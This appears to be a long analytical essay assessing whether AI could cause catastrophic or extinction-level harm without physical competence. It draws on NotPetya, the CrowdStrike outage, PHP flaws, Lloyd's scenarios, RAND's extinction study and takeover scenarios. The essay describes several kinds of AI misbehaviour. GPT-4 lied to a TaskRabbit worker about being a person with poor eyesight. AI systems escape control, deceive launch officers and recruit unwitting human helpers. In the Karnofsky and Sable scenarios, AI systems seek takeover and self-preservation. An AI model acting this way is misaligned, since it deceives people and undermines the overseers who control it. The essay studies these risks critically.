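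Maersk, then the world's largest container shipping company, had to reinstall 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs and 2,500 applications. Its chairman said this would normally take at least six months, according to CIO Dive, but the company did it in ten days. Meanwhile staff coordinated operations by hand, SecurityWeek reports, and shipping volume fell by only 20%. Maersk expected to lose $200 million to $300 million (Security Affairs' *Maersk chair revealed its company reinstalled 45,000 PCs and 4,000 Servers*).

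The quick recovery depended partly on luck. A large Windows network needs domain controllers, servers that record who the users are and what each may do. Maersk had about 150, which served as backups for one another, and NotPetya wiped every one that was online. According to Business Knowledge's *Maersk's NotPetya Meltdown*, the only one left intact was in Ghana, where a power cut had disconnected it. Lloyd's places it in Nigeria. The confusion may have arisen because, according to Andy Greenberg's account in *Wired*, an employee from Ghana flew the disk to Nigeria and handed it to a colleague bound for England.

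Maersk also had to keep NotPetya from reinfecting the restored machines. Deloitte's *UK Impact Report* says that the firm's staff took NotPetya apart to learn how to block it, and helped check more than 1,200 new servers. Microsoft had found a way to break the encryption, but it required unlocking each machine separately, which was too slow. The ships and cranes were undamaged throughout, so Maersk could operate again once its computers worked.

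### CrowdStrike's faulty update

On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent its customers a file that made its security program check a 21st value when the program had only 20. The program read memory it shouldn't have and crashed Windows, and on many machines it did so again at every restart. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but computers that kept crashing at startup usually couldn't download the correction.

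Technicians often had to visit the machines one by one, start them in a reduced mode and delete the file. This took almost no expertise but a lot of manual work. Microsoft estimated that the fault had hit 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. The analytics company Parametrix estimated the direct losses of Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion, so the worldwide loss was higher.

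Some organisations recovered much more slowly than others. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days and claimed losses of $500 million, while its main rivals recovered sooner. Delta's crew-assignment system had fallen behind, so the airline still didn't know where its pilots were after it restarted its computers.

### Destroying data on millions of machines

A worse event would combine CrowdStrike's reach with NotPetya's destructiveness. Maersk's loss per reinstalled machine gives a crude estimate of the cost:

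$200 million to $300 million / 49,000 ≈ $4,100 to $6,100

8.5 million × ($4,100 to $6,100) ≈ $35 billion to $52 billion

This is several times the cost of NotPetya but well short of hundreds of billions of dollars. However, the calculation assumes that everybody could recover as quickly as Maersk, which had help from outside experts. There would not be enough experts to rebuild 8.5 million machines at once. If recovery took five times as long and losses grew in proportion, the total would be about $175 billion to $260 billion.

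These figures may be too high, because a global shipping company may lose much more per computer than an ordinary office. But they show that a digital attack could approach the scale of a catastrophe without damaging any machinery, if repairs took long enough.

### How fast the world patched PHP

CrowdStrike's customers had no warning, but defenders had a head start on two October 2026 flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites. The flaws could let an attacker run commands on a web server without logging in.

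A developer noticed signs of one flaw in PHP in 2024. @IT's *PHP重大脆弱性は「始まり」に過ぎない？* (2026) reports that nobody knew how to exploit it at the time and that PHP's developers could not agree on a fix, a delay that the PHP Foundation now calls a structural failure. On 30 July 2026 the security company Calif began an audit using AI tools, and by 11 August it had identified an exploitable flaw, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026). The maintainers then spent more than two months preparing a fix with security companies, large web hosts and governments.

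The secrecy broke down shortly before the official fix was released, when Calif accidentally published a video of its attack and another company released corrected software early. Amazon had already recorded attempts to exploit the flaws on 17 October, four days before the fix. On the day of the fix, attempts across Cloudflare's network rose from thousands to millions within hours (The Straits Times, *Cloudflare sees millions of exploit attempts after PHP disclosure*). Many organisations took their own sites down as a precaution, including 32 British government services (LBC, *'The most severe flaw in software history'*).

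Owners updated about 4.3 million PHP services on each of the next two days, and then the pace collapsed. Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026) reports that nearly a week after the fix, the scanning company Censys counted 11.2 million corrected services and 32.5 million vulnerable ones. By then only about 346,000 were changing over in a day, according to IT-Administrator's *PHP2Shell* (2026). At that rate the rest would have taken another three months:

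32.4 million / 346,000 per day ≈ 94 days

Some owners were slow, but many had no easy update to install. About 24 million services ran versions so old that PHP's developers no longer issued finished releases for them, though they published source code fixes for some. On 19 November more than half of roughly 50 million exposed servers were still unpatched (Cybernews' *PHP won't let admins catch a break* (2026)). These counts probably overstate the danger, because some Linux suppliers fix the flaw without changing the version number that Censys reads. But the counts also omit the more than half of all PHP services that hide their version.

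Very little of the feared damage followed. About three weeks after the release, ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* (2026) reported millions of attempts but only a handful of confirmed break-ins. A working attack depends on how a particular copy of PHP arranges its memory, and a wrong guess usually crashes the process. Victims now also include a network affiliated with the US government and dozens of firewalls. Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP Releases Patches to Fix 18 Vulnerabilities* (2026) reported that in some attacks on security gateways, intruders also used destructive tools against servers that host many virtual computers.

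Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, credits both the advance notice to large hosts and luck. Luck probably deserves more credit than he gives it, because the roughly 30 million unpatched services were mostly safe too. They were safe because the attack was hard to adapt to each server, and that may not last. According to SC Media's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*, the security company Trail of Bits says it has an unreleased version of the attack that works on standard configurations.

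### Lloyd's scenario of an attack on payments

The largest figures for digital disruption come from modelled scenarios. Lloyd's (2023) and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies modelled an attack in which hackers hide malicious code in a routine update to software that financial companies use to verify payments. Customers can't pay for goods, banks can't clear payments and lending between banks stops. The hackers also scramble data and divert money, and it takes months to find all the damage.

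| Severity | What happens | Stated probability | World economic loss over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | payment systems fail | 3.32% | $2.2 trillion |
| Severe | systems stay down for a long time, with a huge data breach | 0.50% | not in the summary |
| Extreme | the attack also corrupts transaction records and backups | 0.12% | $16 trillion |

The much-quoted $3.5 trillion is the probability-weighted average of the three cases. The other numbers imply a loss of roughly $9 trillion in the severe case. Spread over five years, $3.5 trillion is less than 1% of world output.

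Lloyd's also gives an expected loss of $140 billion, which is the combined probability multiplied by the average loss:

(0.0332 + 0.0050 + 0.0012) × $3.5 trillion ≈ $138 billion

There is a problem with these probabilities. Lloyd's says they cover the next five years, but it also describes the major case as a 1-in-30-year event. A 3.3% chance every year adds up to a much larger chance over five years:

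1 − (29/30)^5 ≈ 16%

If the probabilities are annual, the expected loss over five years is nearly five times as large. Neither reading can be checked against past attacks, because according to Lloyd's none has been as bad as even the mildest case. Lloyd's handles over a fifth of the world's cyber insurance premiums, so it benefits when companies worry about such attacks. The Record's *Lloyd's of London finds hypothetical cyberattack could cost world economy $3.5 trillion* notes that the British government has also found a catastrophic attack on the financial system unlikely.

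The scenario is more useful as a guide to what makes a disruption expensive. When banks can no longer trust their records or backups, the loss is about seven times that of the mildest case.

### What companies and laws count as catastrophic

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is the company's policy on dangerous AI abilities. Its April 2025 version defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The third claim requires harm on roughly that scale.

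California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI models signed in 2025, sets a much lower threshold. It covers risks of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, from a single incident. The AI model must also have done one of several things, such as carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. New York's RAISE Act also uses a $1 billion figure.

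| Event | Estimated loss | Over $1 billion | Over $200 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| NotPetya | about $10 billion | yes | no |
| CrowdStrike outage | at least $5.4 billion | yes | no |
| PHP flaws, to November 2026 | no reliable estimate | no sign of it | no |
| Lloyd's payment scenario | $2.2 trillion to $16 trillion | yes | yes |

(The last column treats "hundreds of billions" as $200 billion, the lowest amount the phrase can mean.) The table compares only dollar amounts. NotPetya and the CrowdStrike outage would not count under California's law, because no AI model caused them and much of the loss came from interrupted business rather than damaged property. But an AI agent that released something like NotPetya on its own could cause a catastrophe under California's definition while reaching only about a twentieth of OpenAI's threshold. People who warn of catastrophic cyberattacks should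 therefore say which threshold they mean.

### The case that digital attacks rarely kill and can be undone

The political scientist Thomas Rid made the best-known skeptical argument in his 2013 book *Cyber War Will Not Take Place*. He argued that code can't hurt anybody directly, so it has to work through a machine or a person. He saw digital attacks as forms of sabotage, espionage and subversion, which often let states pursue their aims with less violence. When he wrote, no cyberattack was known to have killed anyone.

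Cyberattacks now appear to have killed people, but the numbers are still small. *Hacked to Pieces?* (2023), by the health researchers Claire McGlave, Hannah Neprash and Sayeh Nikpay, estimates that ransomware attacks on American hospitals killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021. The attacks killed patients by delaying or disrupting their care, so the attackers didn't need to understand medicine. The estimate covers only patients on Medicare, which insures older and disabled Americans, but even several times that number would be far below thousands.

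Skeptics can add that digital damage is unusually easy to reverse. Lost data, unlike a destroyed bridge, can be restored from a copy, as when Maersk rebuilt its list of users from one surviving disk. The grid operators in Ukraine and the water utilities in Minnesota went back to manual control. NotPetya spread further and faster than almost any human attacker could have planned, but it had little effect on the world economy.

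This is good evidence about attacks that strike once and stop. NotPetya was a fixed program that nobody steered after its release. The reply to Rid is that AI could keep an attack going while people try to repair the damage.

### Many targets at once

Attackers can hit thousands of organisations at once without AI, and this is the best-supported claim here. The NotPetya attack required only one hijacked software update, and a faulty CrowdStrike update accidentally stopped 8.5 million machines.

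AI might help attackers where targets vary too much for one program to work on all of them. With the PHP flaws, for example, attackers were held back by having to tailor the attack to each server. Help Net Security reports that Google has seen attackers use AI tools that change tactics according to how a target responds, though mainly to exploit simple weaknesses. Agents that could do the same with a difficult flaw would remove much of the protection that variety gives. No one has publicly documented agents doing this on a large scale.

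### Adapting during the repairs

Defenders usually have to understand an attack only once. In May 2017 a researcher halted WannaCry, a worm that infected more than 200,000 computers, by registering a web address that it checked before spreading. Deloitte's staff also had to study only one malicious program at Maersk.

An attacker that changed its methods could undo repairs as people made them. Suppose that technicians restore r machines a day and the attacker disables a fraction f of the restored machines again each day. After t days, the number working is

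R(t) = (r / f) × (1 − (1 − f)^t)

which can never exceed r / f. Maersk restored about 4,900 machines a day. If an attacker had disabled 5% of the restored machines daily, the job would have taken about 14 days instead of 10. At 20%, Maersk could never have had more than 24,500 machines working, half its network, however long it kept trying.

The weak point is the assumption that f stays constant. A company can bring f close to zero by rebuilding its machines offline and reconnecting them only after closing the attacker's way in. It would lose time but could eventually recover.

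No test or known break-in has shown AI agents beating an alert opponent such as a repair crew, so whether they could keep f high is conjecture.

### Corrupted backups

People already attack backups. In a 2024 survey by Sophos, a security company that sells protection against such attacks, 94% of organisations hit by ransomware said the attackers had tried to compromise their backups, and more than half of those attempts succeeded. NotPetya nearly destroyed every copy of Maersk's user records, even though it wasn't designed for that company.

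A copy that nobody can reach through the network is a good defence against an attacker who wipes data, but less so against one who quietly alters it. If a company keeps its backups for b days and the attacker has been changing records for d days before anyone notices, no clean copy is left when

d > b

A company that keeps backups for 90 days would have no clean copy left if an attacker went unnoticed for four months. However, changing records without being noticed is harder than deleting them, because the false entries must match records held by others, such as a bank's customers, business partners and regulators. An attacker would need to alter many of those records consistently or make only small changes.

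Attackers sometimes stay hidden for that long, so the danger is realistic for a single company. Lloyd's extreme case, in which records and backups across the financial system can no longer be trusted, has no precedent.

### Power and communications

Crews repairing a digital system need electricity, telephones and a way to log in. In December 2023, attackers wiped thousands of virtual servers at Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator, and cut off service to about 24 million customers. Ukraine's security service said the attackers had been inside the network since at least May. Kyivstar restored its services in roughly eight days, despite the war.

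Kyivstar could do this because the power was on and other networks still worked. A simultaneous attack on power and communications could make each repair depend on the other, since mobile masts need electricity once their batteries run out, and engineers need communications to coordinate the restart of a large grid. Grid operators prepare for this with generators that can start without outside power, and with separate radio or satellite links.

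No known attack has taken down both power and communications across a large region for weeks. Attackers have taken down each separately, but keeping both down would require either breaking in again after every repair or destroying equipment that takes months to replace. AI agents haven't shown that they can outlast defenders, and destroying the equipment usually requires knowledge of the machinery. A long outage of both is the most speculative scenario here, but also the one most likely to kill thousands of people, because hospitals and water pumps can run on backup generators only as long as someone can deliver fuel.

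## RAND's study of extinction, and which threats need physical competence

A blackout that killed thousands of people would be a catastrophe, but nearly everybody would survive it. Arguments about AI "doom" often blur the difference between catastrophe and extinction. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Axios, 2026) notes that some insiders use the word to mean literal extinction while others mean something broader, and that there is no scientific way to calculate the odds. Extinction is much harder to cause than catastrophe, so showing that AI couldn't wipe out humanity would not refute the third claim, that digital harm can become catastrophic without physical competence. A study of extinction is still useful here because it has to cover what an AI would need to do in the physical world.

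### How RAND looked for a way to kill everybody

Michael Vermeer, who also led RAND's paper on robots and software updates, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* with his colleagues Lathrop and Moon in May 2025. He explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and then tried to disprove it. They asked only whether an AI could kill everybody, not whether it would want to, and they didn't count the collapse of civilisation as extinction.

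The first scenario was nuclear war. Even if an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, some people would probably survive, because people are too numerous and too scattered. There are too few warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland, and the fires would put less ash into the air than the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs.

The second was disease. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave fewer than 5,000 survivors out of 8.2 billion, the share killed would have to exceed

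1 − 5,000 / 8,200,000,000 ≈ 99.99994%

The team thought a combination of pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone exposed. Reaching communities that had cut themselves off would be harder. The team couldn't tell whether this scenario was likely to end in extinction, but they couldn't rule it out.

The third was geoengineering, a deliberate change to the climate. Carbon dioxide alone wouldn't make the whole Earth uninhabitable, but a few hundred megatons of the far stronger greenhouse gases that industry can make would. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the RAND report as calling this "a true extinction threat" and a potential falsification of its hypothesis. The report also says it is unclear how AI would be instrumental. Making 300 megatons in ten years would take 30 million tonnes a year, from chemical plants that somebody has to build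 and run, and the AI would have to hide it from international monitoring.

Vermeer and his colleagues concluded that an AI would fail to cause extinction unless it had all of the following:

1. the aim of causing extinction
2. control of key physical systems, such as missile launchers or chemical plants
3. the ability to persuade people to help it and to hide what it was doing
4. the ability to carry on without people to maintain it.

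A catastrophe requires much less than extinction does. A criminal or a hostile state can supply the intent to cause harm, and an accident doesn't need any. The AI also doesn't have to keep running without human maintainers, since an attack that kills ten thousand people would leave enough people to staff the power stations. It may still need to control physical systems or persuade people, but AI agents have already shown some ability to break into computers and change people's minds. RAND's findings are therefore much less reassuring about catastrophe than about extinction. Vermeer himself writes that a nuclear war started by AI would be "cataclysmic".

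### The reply that an AI could take its time

The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on such dangers, replied to RAND a month later in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It objected that an AI much smarter than people would have no reason to limit itself to the three methods RAND examined. That is true, but it would be true of any list, and it doesn't help in judging how likely an unlisted method is.

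Its better objection is that an AI would not need to kill everybody to win. Conquerors usually take control by showing enough strength that people stop resisting. In 1940, after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, a country of 9 million surrendered:

1,150 / 9,000,000 ≈ 0.013%

Once in control, an AI could bring about extinction by any means and over any period. A reply in the article's comments adds that there would be "no hurry", because the AI would have billions of years.

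The example shows that a country can surrender after few deaths, but it leaves out the German army, which had already overrun much of the Netherlands and could have bombed another city. The Dutch surrendered to an opponent with obvious physical force, which an AI with only a network connection would have to acquire. The Observatory suggests that such an AI could manipulate what people believe, or steal money from banks and cryptocurrency exchanges and hire people to do whatever it needed.

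The Observatory also criticises RAND for assuming that an attack with pathogens would require capable robots, when an AI could hire or persuade people instead. This is a little unfair, because according to The Sociable, the RAND report says that an AI would need either human help or capable robots, and raises maintenance as a problem only once the pandemic has killed the helpers. Both sides therefore agree that people could do much of an AI's physical work for a while, but disagree about how much the AI could achieve that way.

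### Four ways to have a physical effect

It helps to sort threat models by how the AI gets its physical results, if it needs any.

- **Wholly digital:** the harm is to accounts, records or software.
- **Existing control systems:** the AI sends commands to machines that computers already operate.
- **People acting for the AI:** it pays, deceives or coerces them into doing physical work.
- **The AI's own machines:** it has robots, laboratories or factories that work without people.

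| Threat | What it would need | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | wholly digital, with some help from people | Most victims send money online, but some schemes use couriers and money mules |
| Financial disruption | wholly digital | Payments and bank records are data |
| Grid attack | existing control systems | Breakers already obey computers, though destroying equipment usually takes engineering knowledge |
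| Engineered pathogen | people acting for the AI, or its own laboratories | Somebody has to do difficult laboratory work correctly |
| Nuclear escalation | people acting for the AI, or existing control systems | The weapons and their crews already exist |
| Permanent takeover | people at first, its own machines in the end | People can stop working for it unless it can replace them |

The table doesn't rank the threats by how much the AI has to understand about the physical world. Deceiving an officer who controls a missile requires less knowledge of physics than wrecking a turbine through its control system, although the missile does far more damage.

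Nuclear escalation poses the biggest problem for the skeptic's fallback position. RAND considered three ways AI could cause it. A government could deliberately put AI into its chain of decisions. An AI could deceive the people who have authority to launch, either with messages about an enemy's intentions or with falsified technical data. Or it could hack the systems that control the weapons. According to the Observatory, RAND considered deception and hacking serious risks, and dismissed them as extinction threats only because some people would survive the nuclear winter. A single warhead on a large city could kill far more than thousands of people, and the AI would not need to know how a warhead works.

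But there is little evidence that an AI could do this. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system wrongly reported that American missiles were coming. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real attack would have involved more missiles. An AI that falsified such data would have to deceive people like him. Language models have out-persuaded experts when the listener had no reason to resist, but they have done much worse when a target revealed nothing.

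Permanent takeover is the hardest threat to classify. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* reports no clear consensus on which abilities could lead to a loss of control, though researchers have seen warning signs such as deception and self-preservation in advanced models. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, describe four runs of an exercise in which participants advised an imaginary US president. Participants first faced a huge cyberattack of unknown origin, then learned about a week later in the scenario that uncontrolled AI agents with no known motive were spreading through the world's digital infrastructure. The exercise tested how officials would respond and assumed the agents had these abilities, so it isn't evidence that real agents could do this.

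### The worker who solved a puzzle for GPT-4

The best-known case of an AI using a person dates from early 2023. Before OpenAI released GPT-4, the Alignment Research Center, whose testing team later became METR, examined whether the model could act on its own. To get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out programs, GPT-4 messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 replied that it was a person with poor eyesight, and the worker solved the puzzle.

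A researcher suggested TaskRabbit to GPT-4 and operated the website for it, though people often tell the story as if GPT-4 had thought of the whole scheme. GPT-4 did come up with the lie, which was impressive at the time. But the worker supplied only eyesight, and the job had no effect on the physical world, so the case is very weak evidence about whether an AI could organise a physical operation.

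### Services for hiring people

By 2026 an agent no longer needed a researcher to operate the website. RentAHuman, a marketplace launched that February, lets agents search for workers, post jobs and pay through a software connection. Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks* mentions an agent that was helping to run a convention, noticed the beer was running low and paid somebody to deliver more. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* called the site "probably just a gimmick", but presented it as an example of what happens when language models act as well as produce words.

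*Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examined all 303 job listings that were public on 20 February. The median pay was $25 per worker. Ninety-nine listings (33%) came through channels meant for software, and some of these arrived in bursts or reused the same template, which suggests automation. That doesn't prove an AI decided to post them, because a person can use the same channels.

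The listings offered places for 12,049 workers, which is probably why early news reports credited the site with more than 11,000 job ads. Only 295 of the places had been filled:

295 / 12,049 ≈ 2.4%

(The paper at one point treats the 295 as listings, which can't be right, since 168 of the 303 listings were still open.) Workers had sent in 50,953 applications, or about 170 for every place filled, so there were plenty of workers but too few employers who followed through. A *WIRED* reporter had the same experience. The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* says that he made no money in two days, although an agent arranging a flower delivery sent him ten messages in 24 hours when he hesitated.

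Some of the jobs were plainly dishonest. Mehta and Deshkumar found offers to pay people to open fraudulent accounts, impersonate others, check on places, post fake enthusiasm on social media, get around login checks and abuse referral schemes. These jobs mostly aid fraud, and the clearest cases looked like the work of human criminals. Seven simple filters would have flagged 52 listings with only one false alarm, but the platform wasn't using them.

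The site was still mainly a curiosity in the autumn. *Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) reports that MIT researcher Iman YeckehZaare looked at 779 listings and found 676 labelled as posted by a human, 72 by an agent and 31 by something else. The founder, Alexander Liteplo, also said that people who run or use agents post most of the jobs. The labels are weak evidence, though, because in February all 99 listings from the software channels were labelled as human in the platform's data.

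One of the stranger jobs paid someone €9 to walk slowly in circles in front of Porto's city hall for ten minutes and film it. The listing gave no reason. This is more worrying than the fraud, because it suggests that people will carry out a harmless-looking errand without knowing what it is for. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, argues that an AI could divide a crime into such errands so that no worker knows the whole plan. Courts may not be able to convict a worker who didn't know about the crime, and they can't convict the software because it has no legal personality or guilty mind. Krook proposes holding users and workers responsible for risks that are common knowledge, and developers for harm to the public.

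How far could an AI get with unwitting helpers? Suppose that a plan requires 20 errands, that one worker in ten fails to do the job, and that one in fifty becomes suspicious and calls the police. The AI can replace the workers who fail, so it needs about 22 people. The chance that none of them reports it is

0.98^22 ≈ 64%

With 500 people it would be

0.98^500 ≈ 0.004%

The numbers are invented, and hardly anybody would report a job like the one in Porto. Still, the numbers suggest that an AI could use strangers for a small plot much more easily than for secretly building a factory. A large project would need a respectable cover, such as an ordinary company whose staff believe in what they are making.

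An AI can already hire for an ordinary company. Andon Labs, the company behind the butter test, runs businesses through AI agents (Fortune, 2026). When its café needed a barista, the agent advertised the job, read the applications, interviewed candidates by phone and made the offers. At its San Francisco shop, an agent called Luna hired two full-time workers, but their legal employer is Andon Labs. An AI acting alone would need a company or a willing person to be the legal employer.

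Encouragement, like payment, can get somebody to act. Krook cites the case of Jaswant Singh Chail, whom police arrested with a crossbow at Windsor Castle in 2021 (Krook's paper places him at Buckingham Palace). Chail had told a companion chatbot that he planned to kill the Queen, and it encouraged him. The judge found that this was part of the reason he went ahead. But Chail was mentally ill and already had the plan, and he failed in an attempt for which the chatbot had given him no new ability.

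### When the helper doesn't know how

A barista already knows how to make coffee, but a beginner relies on the AI's instructions. This difference has the most serious consequences in biology.

The best evidence comes from a randomised trial in the summer of 2025, published as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted a series of tasks resembling the work needed to produce a virus. Half could use language models as well as the internet, and half had only the internet. The core sequence of tasks was completed by 5.2% of the group with AI and 6.6% of the group without it.

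Those percentages amount to about four people out of 77 and five out of 76. With so few successes, the result is compatible with AI cutting a beginner's chances by almost 80% or nearly tripling them. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. For example, 69% of them succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55% of the other group, though this difference could be chance. The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 didn't turn most beginners into competent virologists, but it doesn't show that they gave no help. Nobody seems to have published a comparable trial with the models of 2026.

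Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, are more pessimistic. They argue that safety assessments rely too heavily on the idea that such work requires practical skill that nobody can learn from words, and they want tests that examine the separate parts of the task. The trial is some evidence against their view, since about 95% of the people with AI failed to finish. But a determined group would have longer than one summer and could choose its members.

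Skilled people would be more useful to an attacker than beginners, but expertise hasn't guaranteed success. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists in the early 1990s, and its attempts at biological attacks killed nobody. An AI could also order work from commercial laboratories, whose staff already have the physical skills, without revealing its purpose. This is a good reason for suppliers to check both the order and the customer.

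For now, engineered pathogens support the skeptic's fallback position, because causing a catastrophe with them takes real laboratory competence, either from the AI or from the people it recruits. The danger will grow if models learn to guide beginners reliably, but that will be because the models have acquired some of the physical understanding that skeptics say they lack.

### Two scenarios for AIs without bodies

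Holden Karnofsky, who then co-led the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, set out the case that AIs could win without bodies in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022). He argued that AIs wouldn't have to be much smarter than people, because there could be so many of them. Training an advanced model takes far more computing than running one copy, so whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for a year. Round numbers show how such a figure can arise. If training takes 10^30 operations and one copy needs 10^14 operations a second, then

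copies = 10^30 / (10^14 × 3.15 × 10^7 seconds in a year) ≈ 320 million

Karnofsky imagined that such a population could earn or steal money and recruit human allies by paying, deceiving or blackmailing them, or by making them genuine promises. It could eventually secure sites of its own where people could not easily switch it off.

Parts of Karnofsky's scenario look less far-fetched than they did in 2022. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents worked together on the attack on Hugging Face, and agents can now hire people. But Karnofsky's AIs lack only bodies. They are as capable as human experts in general, including in science and engineering, so they would know how to build a power station even though they couldn't do the physical work themselves. The scenario therefore does little to support the third claim, which is about systems that lack physical competence.

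Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute assume an even more capable AI in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In their story, an AI called Sable escapes its developer's control, obtains money and computing power, and works through people who mostly don't know whom they are serving. It then causes a pandemic with an engineered disease. Many people survive and depend on Sable for treatments, so they give it more computers, and they build robots to replace the workers who died. Humanity dies out only later, when Sable no longer needs people.

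Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim that events would follow this course. They compare the problem to playing chess against a much stronger program, where you can't predict its moves but can predict that you will lose. The comparison is fair if both sides start with the same pieces. Even a very strong player can lose after giving up her queen and both rooks, and an AI that depends on its opponents for electricity starts with a similar handicap. The size of the handicap depends on how long the AI needs people.

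### Who keeps the power on?

An AI runs on chips in data centers, which need people to supply electricity, cooling and repairs. RAND argues that if an AI killed most people, the infrastructure it depends on "would almost certainly shut down". This is the best argument against quick extinction scenarios.

Electricity would fail first, because power stations need fuel and staff, and grids need people to repair them. A small site with solar panels, batteries and a store of spare parts could last much longer, but its chips would wear out. If a tenth of the working chips failed each year and nobody made more, half would be gone after

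ln(0.5) / ln(0.9) ≈ 6.6 years

The failure rate is a guess. Making new chips is much harder than running old ones. Advanced chip factories rely on thousands of suppliers around the world for machines, very pure chemicals and spare parts, and those suppliers rely on mines, ships and roads. To do without people, an AI would need robots that could do most of this work, including repairs in places not designed for robots, and robots can't do that yet.

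Karnofsky's AIs could deal with the objection by keeping their human allies. The Observatory's example from 1940 is also more convincing here than as an argument about force, because the Dutch kept the trains and power stations running under German occupation. But workers have some power over anyone who depends on them. Technicians who realised what they were maintaining could stop, so the AI would have to hide its control, divide them or make them afraid. It would have to keep this up for as long as it needed them, probably years, and no experiment has tested a model's influence over people for nearly that long.

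Sable waits while people build the machines that will replace them. This is the more plausible answer, since companies already have good commercial reasons to build capable robots and automate factories, but it means that physical competence is still necessary. The AI depends on human labor until the machines are good enough, which gives society some time to notice and respond, depending on how quickly robots improve.

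The objection assumes that the AI wants to survive, but an AI that aimed only at extinction, or a group of people using one for that purpose, might not care whether the computers kept running. RAND answers that somebody would still have to find and kill the isolated survivors after society collapsed, which a system without electricity couldn't do.
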